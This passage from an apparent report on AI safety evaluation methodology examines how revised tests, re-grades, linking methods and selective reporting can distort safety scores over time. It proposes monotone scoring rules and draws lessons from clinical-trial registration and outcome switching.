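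The telecom result was wrong. Some telecom conversations were recorded in a "solo" mode, which the command detected by checking for one agent name. Four files used a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the simulated world without the customer's tools. Each time it replayed one of the customer's actions, it got a "not found" message and printed a warning, but it raised no error and still printed a final score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17.

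Anyone who knew the old scores would notice a fall of 82 points. If the missing tools had mattered in only a few tasks, the score might have fallen by 3 points and looked like the effect of a stricter rubric.

Liu proposes that every score name the version of the grading code and of the task data behind it. A re-grade should list each result that changed and stop when too many replayed actions fail to match the record. Leaderboard maintainers should publish the scores from before and after a change, as τ²-bench's maintainers did for banking. For a private safety test, a developer could publish the list of changed verdicts by case number, with a reason for each, and keep the prompts secret.

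The list would show which verdicts changed, but not whether the new ones are right. Evaluators can check the replay by first running the saved answers through the old grader, which should reproduce the recorded scores. If it doesn't, the problem is in the replay, not the new rubric.

### Linking through shared cases

Sometimes an overlap run is impossible because the old model is no longer available. Exam boards have a similar problem every year, since last year's pupils won't sit this year's paper. They solve it by repeating some questions. A repeated question is as hard as it was before, so any change in its apparent difficulty comes from the scale.

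In the simplest method, the board estimates the difficulty of each question on the same scale as the ability of each pupil, separately for each year. It then shifts the new scale by the average difference on the shared questions:

score on old scale = score on new scale + (mean difficulty of shared questions on old scale − their mean difficulty on new scale)

If the shared questions average 50 on the old scale and 45 on the new one, every new score rises by 5, so a score of 60 becomes 65.

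For this to work on a safety test, the shared cases must be exactly as hard as before, with the same wording, rubric, grader and conditions. If the cases have leaked into the new models' training data, those models will find them easier, and their average difficulty might come out at 42 instead of 45. The formula then adds 8 points instead of 5, and the developer gains 3 points because the models are familiar with the questions, not because they have improved.

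The shared cases must also be numerous enough and resemble the rest of the test. METR found that leaving out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks from one benchmark. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. A developer that chose the shared cases after seeing the results could produce almost any link it wanted between the versions' scores.

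Finally, adding a constant assumes that a point represents the same amount everywhere on both scales. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that on METR's tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A correction worked out on short tasks may therefore be badly wrong for long ones.

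### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, extends linking from two tests to many. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all these values together. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, because the scores of models tested on two of them show how much harder one is than the other.

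For example, if two benchmarks both have a = 1 and a model scores 80% on the first and 30% on the second, the second is about 2.2 units harder. Another model that scores 50% on the second should score about 90% on the first, even if nobody has tested it there. Evaluators can therefore drop a benchmark once models saturate it and keep using the same scale.

This works as well as it does because capabilities tend to rise together, so a single number captures much of the difference between models. There is less reason to expect safety scores to move together. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant got worse on gore while its self-harm score barely changed. In a single safety number, better resistance to jailbreaks could offset worse answers about self-harm, and most readers would want to know about both.

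Safety scores also cluster near 100%, where the S-shaped curve is nearly flat. On this scale, moving from 99.8% to 99.9% is as large a change as moving from 50% to 67%, so one or two grading mistakes could noticeably change a model's position. Many safety tests are also private, and developers mostly run them on their own models, so there are few results for linking one test to another.

A fitted scale can even lower a model's score when its results improve. METR estimates time horizons from a similar curve, and as an experiment it changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and removing them made it steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A safety index with this flaw could show a model getting worse because it had stopped making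 elementary mistakes.

Even for capability, a model's position on the scale is weak evidence of whether it is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Errors that add up over several revisions

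A test revised five times needs five links, each with some error. If each link is off by about 2 points in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the total error is typically around 4.5 points (2 × √5). If all five are off by 2 points in the same direction, the total error is 10 points.

Price statisticians call this problem chain drift. Suppose two goods each cost $1 and each make up half of spending. One goes on sale for 50 cents, and the price index falls from 100 to 75. Shoppers stock up, so the cheaper good now makes up 80% of spending. When its price returns to $1, the statistician weights the increase by that new share, and the index rises by 80%, to 135. Both prices are back where they started, but the chained index shows 35% inflation.

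Safety tests may also drift in a consistent direction. If a developer builds each new test from the previous model's failures and links its scores to those from the previous test, the linked scores can rise for years without any real improvement in safety.

A developer can check a chain of version-to-version score adjustments for drift by running one old model on every version of the test. Comparing the model's scores on versions one and six shows the combined effect of all five revisions on its score. If the chained adjustments give a different result, the chain has drifted. The old model will eventually fail or pass nearly everything, so the developer should start running a newer reference model alongside it well before then.

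### When to mark a break

A developer should end one series of scores and start another when no conversion between the old and new scores is good enough. The clearest case is a change in what the test measures. After a developer rewrites its policy on medical advice, for example, the old and new violation rates count violations of different rules. A conversion would estimate how the old model would have scored under rules it was never trained to follow. That estimate may be useful, but it doesn't continue the old series.

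A break in the series is also the better choice when the scores of models tested on both versions shift by very different amounts, when the shared cases have leaked, or when the old test is saturated. If every available model scores 99.9% on the old test, comparing their scores on the two versions can't show whether the new version favors some of them.

METR may have reached this point. In February, METR (2026) reported that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR also asked models to design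 new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Results on such open-ended work may not belong on the same trend line as results on programming tasks that a computer can check.

For the January revision, METR both linked the versions and marked the break between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page shows TH1 and TH1.1 as separate series, above a dated log that includes the March correction. METR also drew a "stitched" trend, which uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new ones for later models. Its doubling time is 196 days, the same as before the revision, so a reader who saw only that figure would miss the much faster growth that TH1.1 shows since 2023.

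τ²-bench put its old and new results on separate tabs with release 2.0.0 and warned that the two are not comparable.

Scores from before a break remain valid for the test that produced them, but they become less informative about current models over time. Gilda and Gilda propose giving every result an expiry date, after which readers should treat the result as "uncertain, not disproved".

A developer could abuse breaks by starting a new series whenever the old one turned downward. It should therefore publish the overlap run even when it considers the results too inconsistent to link the two series. If its new model scored 4 points lower than its predecessor on the old test, readers should see that before the new series begins.

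## Scoring rules that a change of test cannot raise

An overlap run protects readers only if the developer does one and publishes the result. A developer could instead commit to a scoring rule under which it gains nothing by changing the test.

Let r be the full record of a model's test results so far, and H(r) the safety result that the developer publishes from that record, with higher values meaning safer. Let a be any change to the measurement that the developer can make alone. The rule H is *monotone* if

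H(a(r)) ≤ H(r) for every record r and every change a

The definition holds the model fixed, so a developer can still publish a better result by building a safer model. It also excludes changes that need an outsider's consent. A rule can be monotone against some changes and not others, so anyone who calls a rule monotone should list the changes it covers. Monotonicity alone doesn't make a rule useful, since a rule that gives every model a zero is also monotone.

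None of the system cards discussed above uses such a rule. The definition, the four rules and the worked example below are original to this report, but they draw on medical statistics and machine-learning competitions.

### A worse model on an easier test

Suppose a developer tests an old model and a new one on the same 1,000 cases, with 800 in part A and 200 harder ones in part B. The new model does slightly worse on both parts. The developer then drops part B, makes the rubric for part A more lenient and adds 200 easy cases.

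| Version of the test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 840 of 1,000 (84.0%) | 822 of 1,000 (82.2%) |
| Part B dropped | 720 of 800 (90.0%) | 712 of 800 (89.0%) |
| Rubric softened | 746 of 800 (93.3%) | 736 of 800 (92.0%) |
| Easy cases added | 944 of 1,000 (94.4%) | 934 of 1,000 (93.4%) |

The new model is worse in every row. But a reader who sees only the old model's first score and the new model's last score will see a rise from 84.0% to 93.4%, with both scores based on 1,000 cases.

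*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a uniform average implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable. Adding easy cases therefore raises the score. Adding k cases with pass rate q to n cases with average m changes the average by k(q − m)/(n + k), which is positive whenever the new cases are easier than the old ones. If the developer expanded the original test with 2,560 cases that the new model always passes, the score would reach 95%, but the model would still have all 178 of its original failures.

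### Fixed denominator

Under this rule, the developer registers N cases before testing, and the score is always the number of passes divided by N. Any case that the developer withdraws, loses or never runs counts as a failure. (On a test of a dangerous skill, it counts as the unsafe outcome.)

Withdrawing a case cannot raise the score, because it either removes a pass or leaves the number of passes unchanged, and N stays the same.

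In the example, dropping part B now lowers the new model's score to 71.2% instead of raising it to 89.0%. The softer rubric still raises the score, to 73.6%, by creating 24 extra passes. The easy cases don't affect the score as long as they form a separate test with its own N. If the developer could add them to the old N, the score would rise to 934 out of 1,200, or 77.8%. The rule also can't stop a developer from registering easy cases in the first place.

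Medical researchers have a similar rule, because a treatment looks better than it is if the patients it fails drop out and are not counted. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) sets out the intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers follow and analyze patients in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they keep to the treatment. It also describes a "composite" strategy, in which a patient who stops treatment because it is toxic counts as a failure. This is closer to how the fixed denominator handles a withdrawn case.

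A developer that borrowed the phrase "intention to treat" would have to define it, because researchers use it in different ways. In *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, Chaplin and Dwan (2024) distinguish two principles: analyzing people by assigned group and measuring the outcome for everyone. They note that some researchers use the term when they apply only one.

Trials of ways to stop smoking come closest to the fixed denominator. By convention, researchers count people who can't be reached at the end as still smoking, and Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, estimate that about 80% of trial reports do so. But they also show how this can distort a comparison. In one data set, 28% of outcomes were missing in the control group and 18% in the treatment group. An analysis of the known outcomes gave an odds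 ratio of 0.71, where a figure below 1 favors the treatment. Counting everyone missing as a smoker moved it to 0.62. The treatment looked better because the control group had more missing people to count as failures. (Neither result was statistically significant.)

The fixed denominator has the same weakness, which matters because old models are harder to run than new ones. Suppose an old model and a new one each pass 90% of the cases they complete, but the old one completes 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one completes 990. With missing cases counted as failures, they score 81.0% and 89.1%. Losing results cannot raise a model's own score, but a developer could widen the gap between the two models by losing some of the old model's results.

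The remedy is to count missing cases against whatever the developer wants to claim. The analysis plan for the STEPCARE trial, *Sedation, temperature and pressure after cardiac arrest and resuscitation*, defines a "worst-best" scenario in which every missing patient in the experimental group did badly and every missing control patient did well. The same rule leaves the new model at 89.1% and raises the old one to 91.0%, so the developer couldn't claim an improvement.

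Economists treat missing data more generally by calculating the lowest and highest values the true figure could take. If M of the N outcomes are missing and P of the rest are passes, the score on all N cases must lie between P/N and (P + M)/N. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of this bound equals the share of missing outcomes, and that the bound requires no assumption about why they are missing. The range of possible scores for GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified was a bound of this kind.

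Using a fixed denominator gives the lower end of the bound, which can be very pessimistic. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. With 2% of cases missing, the bound is only two percentage points wide, so the practical solution is to lose few cases.

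A developer could publish both ends and let readers decide, but readers may not be suspicious enough. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it only when it was favorable. Many recipients were too trusting about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. This is a reason to build suspicion of withheld information into the score.

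### Cumulative failure list

The developer also keeps a list of every confirmed failure, with the case, the answer, the date and the rubric used. It re-tests each later model on the whole list. It can mark an entry as fixed but can't delete it, which an append-only log could enforce. The headline figure is the number of entries the current model still fails.

A change of test can't lower this number, provided that each re-test uses the original rubric. In the example, the 90 failures from part B stay on the list after the developer drops that part, as do the 24 failures that the softer rubric would excuse. The two failures on the easy cases bring the total to 180, compared with only 66 on the final version of the test.

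Publishing the percentage of failures fixed would undo this, because a developer could raise the percentage by adding a hundred trivial failures and fixing them all. Re-tests also need a fixed number of attempts, all of which count. A model that gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time will pass a single re-test 90% of the time without any improvement, but has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 in a row.

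A developer can train its next model on the prompts in the list of failures, which may correct the model's responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, so re-tests should include new variants. The list also grows as more effort goes into finding failures, so a careful developer may have a longer list than a careless one. Developers should therefore report the number of attempts alongside the number of failures.

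### Running minimum

For a single model, let S(t) be its score on test number t and L(t) the published headline:

L(t) = min(L(t−1), S(t))

The first headline score is the first test score. After each new test, the headline becomes the smaller of the previous headline and the new score, so it can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. This holds whether the developer changed the cases, the rubric, the grader or all three.

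| Version of the test | Simple average | Fixed denominator | Failures on the list | Running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.2% | 82.2% | 178 | 82.2% |
| Part B dropped | 89.0% | 71.2% | 178 | 82.2% |
| Rubric softened | 92.0% | 73.6% | 178 | 82.2% |
| Easy cases added | 93.4% | 73.6% | 180 | 82.2% |

The closest published work comes from programming competitions in which teams submit one model after another and a leaderboard shows each team's best score. A team that submits often enough can climb by exploiting chance fluctuations in its scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed posting a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. They proved that their leaderboard's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root.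 Their leaderboard also held up well when they deliberately attacked it, and it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary one on real competition data.

The theorem doesn't carry over to the running minimum, because their rule keeps the best score rather than the worst, and because in a competition the test stays the same while the models change. The margin does carry over. A developer could lower the headline score only when a new score falls below it by, say, two points, and the rule would still be monotone.

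The running minimum keeps the headline score from rising only after the first test. A developer could begin with an easy test and never run a harder one. It could also replace a low headline score by releasing a new model, which has no earlier results.

The rule also penalizes a developer that replaces a saturated test with a better one. If a model scores 99% on the old test and 70% on the new one, its headline score drops by 29 points although its behavior hasn't changed. In this case, it makes more sense to mark a break and start a second running minimum, with the first still shown beside it.

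### Dominance

A developer may call a new model safer than an old one only if the new model scores at least as well on every version of the test that both have taken. Each additional version adds a condition, so it can rule out the claim but can't justify one that earlier versions ruled out.

In the example, the new model trails on all four versions. Even if the easy cases had given it the lead on the last version, it would not have counted as safer, because it scored lower on the original test. Likewise, neither of the two models in the previous section counts as safer than the other, because each led on one version of a test.

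A developer could get around the rule as stated by not running the new model on any version of the test where it might lose. The developer therefore has to run the new model on the test behind the old model's last published score before making any claim. All runs count, so the developer can't keep repeating a test until it gets the result it wants.

A stricter formula also makes other kinds of gaming harder. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to push a chosen model to the top of a leaderboard. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard used a plain average and 22 if it used the share of rivals that a model beats on each task. The developers in this study could train on leaked test data but couldn't change the test. Under the dominance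 rule, a developer would have to train on every task where its model trailed the model it wanted to beat.

The drawback is that many comparisons produce no verdict. If two models are equally safe, each has only about a 3% chance of matching or beating the other on all five of five independent tests. Even if the new model is better on each test by one standard error of the difference, it will come out ahead on all five only 42% of the time. A developer could agree in advance to ignore shortfalls smaller than some tolerance, such as two standard errors. An equally safe model would then pass all five tests about 89% of the time, but the developer could honestly claim only that the model is no less safe, not that it is safer.

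### Noise and locked-in mistakes

The running minimum is biased downward, because every score contains some random error and the rule keeps the lowest score. With five independent scores and a standard error of 1 point (about what 1,000 cases give at a pass rate of 90%), the lowest score is on average 1.2 points below the true one. With 100 cases per test, it is about 3.5 points below.

This bias makes a model look less safe than it is, and it also makes the next model look better by comparison. An old model that has taken five tests scores 1.2 points too low on average, while a new model that has taken one test has no such bias. Readers who compared the two running minimums would see progress even if the models were equally safe. They should use the dominance rule instead, because it compares the models on the same tests.

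Confidence limits remove most of the bias. The developer can calculate an upper 95% limit for each score, 1.64 standard errors above it, and publish the lowest of these limits. After five tests with a standard error of 1 point, the published limit is on average about half a point above the true score, with a 23% chance of being below it. The headline still can't rise, but a developer can start with a higher one by making the first test small. A model that passes 90% of its cases would start with a limit of 94.9% after 100 cases and 91.6% after 1,000, so the rule needs a minimum number of cases.

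Mistakes are a more serious problem than noise. A running minimum would have made the 82-point drop in the faulty re-grade of τ²-bench permanent. Similarly, a failure that a grader wrongly confirms would stay on the cumulative list.

The developer therefore needs a way to correct its record, but an outsider should have to approve every correction that improves the result. The rule then remains monotone in the sense defined above. Corrections that worsen the result need no approval. The developer should keep both the wrong value and the corrected one visible, so that readers can see how often it asks for corrections and how large they are.

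Printing the latest raw score beside the monotone one solves much of the remaining problem. From a line such as "82.2% lowest on record, 93.4% on the current test", readers can see that either the test has changed or one of the results is wrong, and they can ask which. The lower number should come first, since the developer will probably quote the higher one in its publicity anyway.

### The incentive to test less

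Under a running minimum, another test can lower the headline score but never raise it. A developer that cared only about the score would stop after the first test. The failure list and the dominance rule also discourage further testing, because each new test could add a failure to the list or a comparison that the developer loses.

Economists have studied this problem in other industries. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets bad news can keep quiet, and consumers can't tell whether it is hiding something or never looked. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm can't hide bad news, so the information is worth less to it and it gathers less.

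As a simplified example, suppose half of all products are safe, and a firm earns 100 if buyers know its product is safe, 0 if they know it is unsafe, and otherwise an amount proportional to how likely they think it is to be safe. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm earns an average of 50 whether or not it tests, before the cost of the test, so it has no reason to test. Under voluntary disclosure, suppose a third of firms test and hide bad results. Buyers then put the chance that a silent firm's product is safe at 40%, so a silent firm earns 40. A firm that tests earns 100 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70, which is 30 more than it would earn without testing.

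Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either regime can be better for society. But Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), found that the freedom to stay silent leads to too much information-gathering, and that sellers should have to disclose. In a model by Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, stricter monitoring reduces selective reporting but also discourages research whose results the firm would have reported honestly, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

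Evidence from drug trials only partly fits these models. In 2017, the FDA tightened its rules on reporting trial results. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, found that companies then reported 75% of unsuccessful mid-stage trials within two years, up from 60%. But the median time to complete such a trial also rose, from about 700 days to about 900, and companies were slower to follow an early trial with another. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies suspended more projects and started fewer after a 2007 disclosure law.

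Both teams attribute the change mainly to companies learning from one another's results, not to a fear of publishing their own. Waiting for a rival's trial makes sense when two drugs work the same way. An AI developer can learn about attacks from a rival's report, but not how often its own model fails. So the drug studies are good evidence that disclosure rules affect how much companies test, but weak evidence that AI developers would test less to avoid bad news.

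According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers may still not want to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host a review if the public never hears about it, though they would then face no public pressure to act on its findings.

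The most direct answer is to require a minimum amount of testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, mandatory disclosure would not reduce it. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this, and give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A minimum for AI models would have similar gaps. It would also have to be demanding. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) shows that sellers who choose their own tests tend toward simple pass-or-fail ones, and that raising the standard for certification can give buyers better information.

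The fixed denominator helps enforce such a minimum. If the required cases are among the N that the developer registered, skipping one counts as a failure, so the developer does at least as well by running it. The developer still has an incentive to avoid optional tests, but recording who found each failure on the cumulative list could weaken it. A failure that the developer found and fixed reflects well on its testing, while one that a customer or an outside researcher found first suggests that the developer didn't look hard enough.

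## Fixing the test plan in advance: lessons from clinical trial registration

The fixed denominator in the previous section works only if the developer puts the number of cases on record before seeing any results. The developer needs to do the same for the rubric, the grader and the number of attempts. Researchers call this pre-specification, and medicine has practiced it on a large scale for more than two decades, with mixed results.

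Medical trials need a test plan fixed in advance because they measure many things at once. Suppose investigators test a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%, so investigators who can choose their main outcome afterward can report a success in that share of trials. Reporting different outcomes from the planned ones without saying so is called outcome switching. A developer that runs ten safety tests and features whichever one improved can likewise report an improvement that is due to luck.

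### What a trial registry records

A trial registry is a public database where investigators describe a trial, ideally before they enroll the first patient. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists what an entry in the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, must contain: the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, recruitment status, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the main measure of whether the trial succeeded, such as deaths within a year.

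Investigators can edit a registry entry later, but registries that meet the World Health Organization's standards must save a history of the changes (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*). A reader can look up the version in force when enrollment began and compare its primary outcome with the one in the published paper. If the investigators replaced "deaths within one year" with "hospital admissions within six months" after the trial ended, the history contains both versions and their dates.

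ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 under a 1997 US law. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring trials to be registered before enrollment if they were to be published in its members' journals, and the number of registered trials rose sharply. The United States and the European Union now also legally require registration of most drug and device trials. The US requirement comes from a 2007 law that also covers the reporting of results, and the Department of Health and Human Services tightened the reporting rules in a regulation that took effect in January 2017.

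### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The investigators registered none of the 30 earlier trials before publication and all of the 25 later ones.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
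|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If none of those twelve overlap with the two successes, investigators who were free to pick their main outcome afterward could have reported a benefit in 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost exactly the rate before 2000.

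This before-and-after comparison suggests that registration caused the fall but can't prove it, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every trial in one period was registered and none in the other, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials were no less likely to use a placebo for comparison (64%, against 60% earlier), so tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI's greater involvement in designing trials is another possible explanation.

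By a rough count from their tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate measure such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery as the primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing deaths, so this change may explain some of the drop in successes. It can't explain all of it, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

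The other problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry existed. For those 18, registration may have fixed the outcomes before the paper came out, but it can't have fixed them before the work began. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can tell from these 55 trials how much.

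### How often papers depart from the registry

Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that compared registry entries with published papers. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome, and the middle half of the studies found between 17% and 45%. Some investigators had dropped the registered outcome, demoted it to a secondary one, or changed when they measured it, while others had introduced a new primary outcome. Where the reviewers could tell which result a change favored, it favored a statistically significant one about half the time.

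The discrepancy rate was higher, at 41%, in studies limited to outcomes registered in advance, even though investigators who register on time are presumably more careful. One likely reason is that an investigator who registers late can copy the outcome from the finished paper, so the two match. A low discrepancy rate may therefore mean that investigators registered late rather than that they kept to their plans.

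Commercial motives don't explain the pattern well. Nine of the studies compared trials with and without industry funding. Eight found no significant difference in discrepancies, and the ninth found fewer in the industry-funded trials.

Many trial registry entries are too late or too vague to be usefully compared with the published trial. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) traced 559 published trials back to the registry.

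| What the researchers found | Trials |
|---|---|
| No registration | 4 |
| Registration after the study had ended | 92 |
| Missing or unclear primary outcome in the registry | 74 |
| Clear primary outcome, changed in the paper | 130 |
| Clear primary outcome, unchanged in the paper | 259 |

Only 46% of the trials had a clear and timely registry entry that matched the paper. Compliance doesn't appear to be improving quickly. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials published from 2017 to 2021 in journals on digestive and liver diseases, long after the editors' requirement took effect. Investigators had registered 69% of them in advance and 17% late, and had not registered the other 14%. The registration rate did not change significantly over the five years.

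In *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2015) analyzed 13,238 completed trials to see whether registry edits were associated with better results. Trials whose primary outcome was changed after completion had 1.53 times the odds of a significant result. Roughly 20% of these trials had a significant result, compared with 14% of the others.

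The finding is weaker than it looks. By Ramagopalan and colleagues' definition, 95% of the trials had changed their primary outcome at some point, which leaves a very small comparison group. Many of those edits may have only corrected typing errors or reworded a sentence. The researchers also didn't check whether the changed outcome was the one that had the significant result. A version history in which nearly every entry has changed is hard to use, because readers have to find the few edits that matter among thousands of trivial ones.

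### COMPare and the response to corrections

Outcome switching goes unnoticed until someone compares the registry entry with the published paper. COMPare's *Tracking switched outcomes in clinical trials* describes how an Oxford team did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals during a period between October 2015 and January 2016. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in *COMPare* that nine of the 67 trials had reported everything correctly and 58 needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that 354 planned outcomes went unreported and 357 new ones were added without explanation.

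All five journals endorse the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which let investigators change an outcome if they declare and explain the change in the paper. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. According to a companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *BMJ* accepted all of its letters as online comments, and *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, but only after an average of 150 days. Correspondence with the editors showed that many of them misunderstood the guidelines their journals had endorsed.

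Twenty teams of investigators replied to the published letters, but only eight clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Some thought they could settle the outcomes after the trial had started, as long as they did so before learning which patients had received which treatment. Some cited protocols that weren't public and listed different outcomes from the registry, and others in effect asked readers to trust them.

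One team objected that COMPare had exaggerated the problem by counting measurements of the same symptom at different times, for example at 3, 6 and 9 months, as separate outcomes. The objection has some merit, because a single questionnaire could add half a dozen outcomes to the total. But an investigator who can choose among six dates after seeing the results has six chances to find a significant one, so the plan needs to specify the date.

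### PACE and the moved threshold

The PACE trial compared ordinary specialist care with other treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in 641 British patients, including cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) and graded exercise therapy (GET), a program of gradually increasing exercise. The investigators published their protocol in 2007.

In the protocol, the primary outcome was the share of patients who improved by a set amount on two self-rated scales, for fatigue and physical function. In May 2010, several months after they finished collecting data, the investigators replaced it with the average score on each scale. They still reported improvement rates, but used an easier definition of improvement. They also lowered the physical function score required for recovery from 85 out of 100 to 60. Patients needed a score of 65 or less to enter the trial, so a patient could get slightly worse and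 still meet this part of the recovery definition.

*Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018) applied the original definitions as closely as possible to data that a freedom-of-information request had made public.

| Outcome | Definition | CBT | GET | Specialist care only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Protocol | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Improved | Published paper | 59% | 61% | 45% |
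| Recovered | Protocol | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Recovered | Published paper | 22% | 22% | 7% |

The new definitions increased the rates for treated patients about threefold or more. But the improvement rate without the treatments rose even faster, so the treatments' relative advantage shrank. Treated patients were about twice as likely to improve under the protocol's definition, but only about 1.3 times as likely under the published one. The change did affect the conclusion about recovery, because the differences between groups were significant only under the new definition.

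In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) defend the changes. They say they changed only the scoring, on statistical advice, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees and before anyone had analyzed the data. They consider a composite of two scales hard to interpret. They prefer the later definitions of recovery because the resulting rates fit other studies and their clinical experience, and because the original thresholds were so high that hardly anyone met them.

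Getting approval before the analysis prevents anyone from choosing a threshold by looking at the comparison between groups. This protection is weaker in a trial like PACE, where patients and therapists knew who was receiving which treatment and could form an impression of how the trial was going. The investigators have also said only that they changed the definition of recovery before that analysis, never exactly when.

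The two sides disagree even about the results under the original definition of improvement. The p-values for CBT and GET were 0.015 and 0.010. The critics divided the usual cutoff of 0.05 by six, the number of comparisons in the protocol, which gives 0.008, and neither p-value falls below that. Sharpe and colleagues would divide by two, which gives 0.025, and both do. The protocol listed the comparisons but didn't say how to correct for their number, so each side could choose a correction that supported its own conclusion.

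Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, trace the dispute to a disagreement over what a protocol is. The investigators see it as a preliminary plan they can improve, while the critics see it as a contract. The investigators could have satisfied both views by publishing the results under both definitions in 2011. Instead, they posted the protocol-based improvement rates on a website in 2016, shortly after being directed to release the data.

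### Differences between trials and AI tests

Registration in medicine depends on people who compare the plan with the report and on editors who can refuse a paper. System cards have no such editor, so if an AI developer registers a plan and then ignores it, the consequences depend on whether an outsider notices and whether anyone with influence over the developer cares.

Safety tests are also faster to run than drug trials. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, patients and ethics committees, so its starting date is hard to fake. A developer can run a safety test in an afternoon, look at the score, and register the "plan" the next morning. Carro, Burnell and colleagues call this covert post-registration in *PREP-Eval*. They argue that public registration discourages it, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that a developer can't easily make once it has run the test.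 The developer could also register the plan before it finishes training the model, when there is nothing yet to test.

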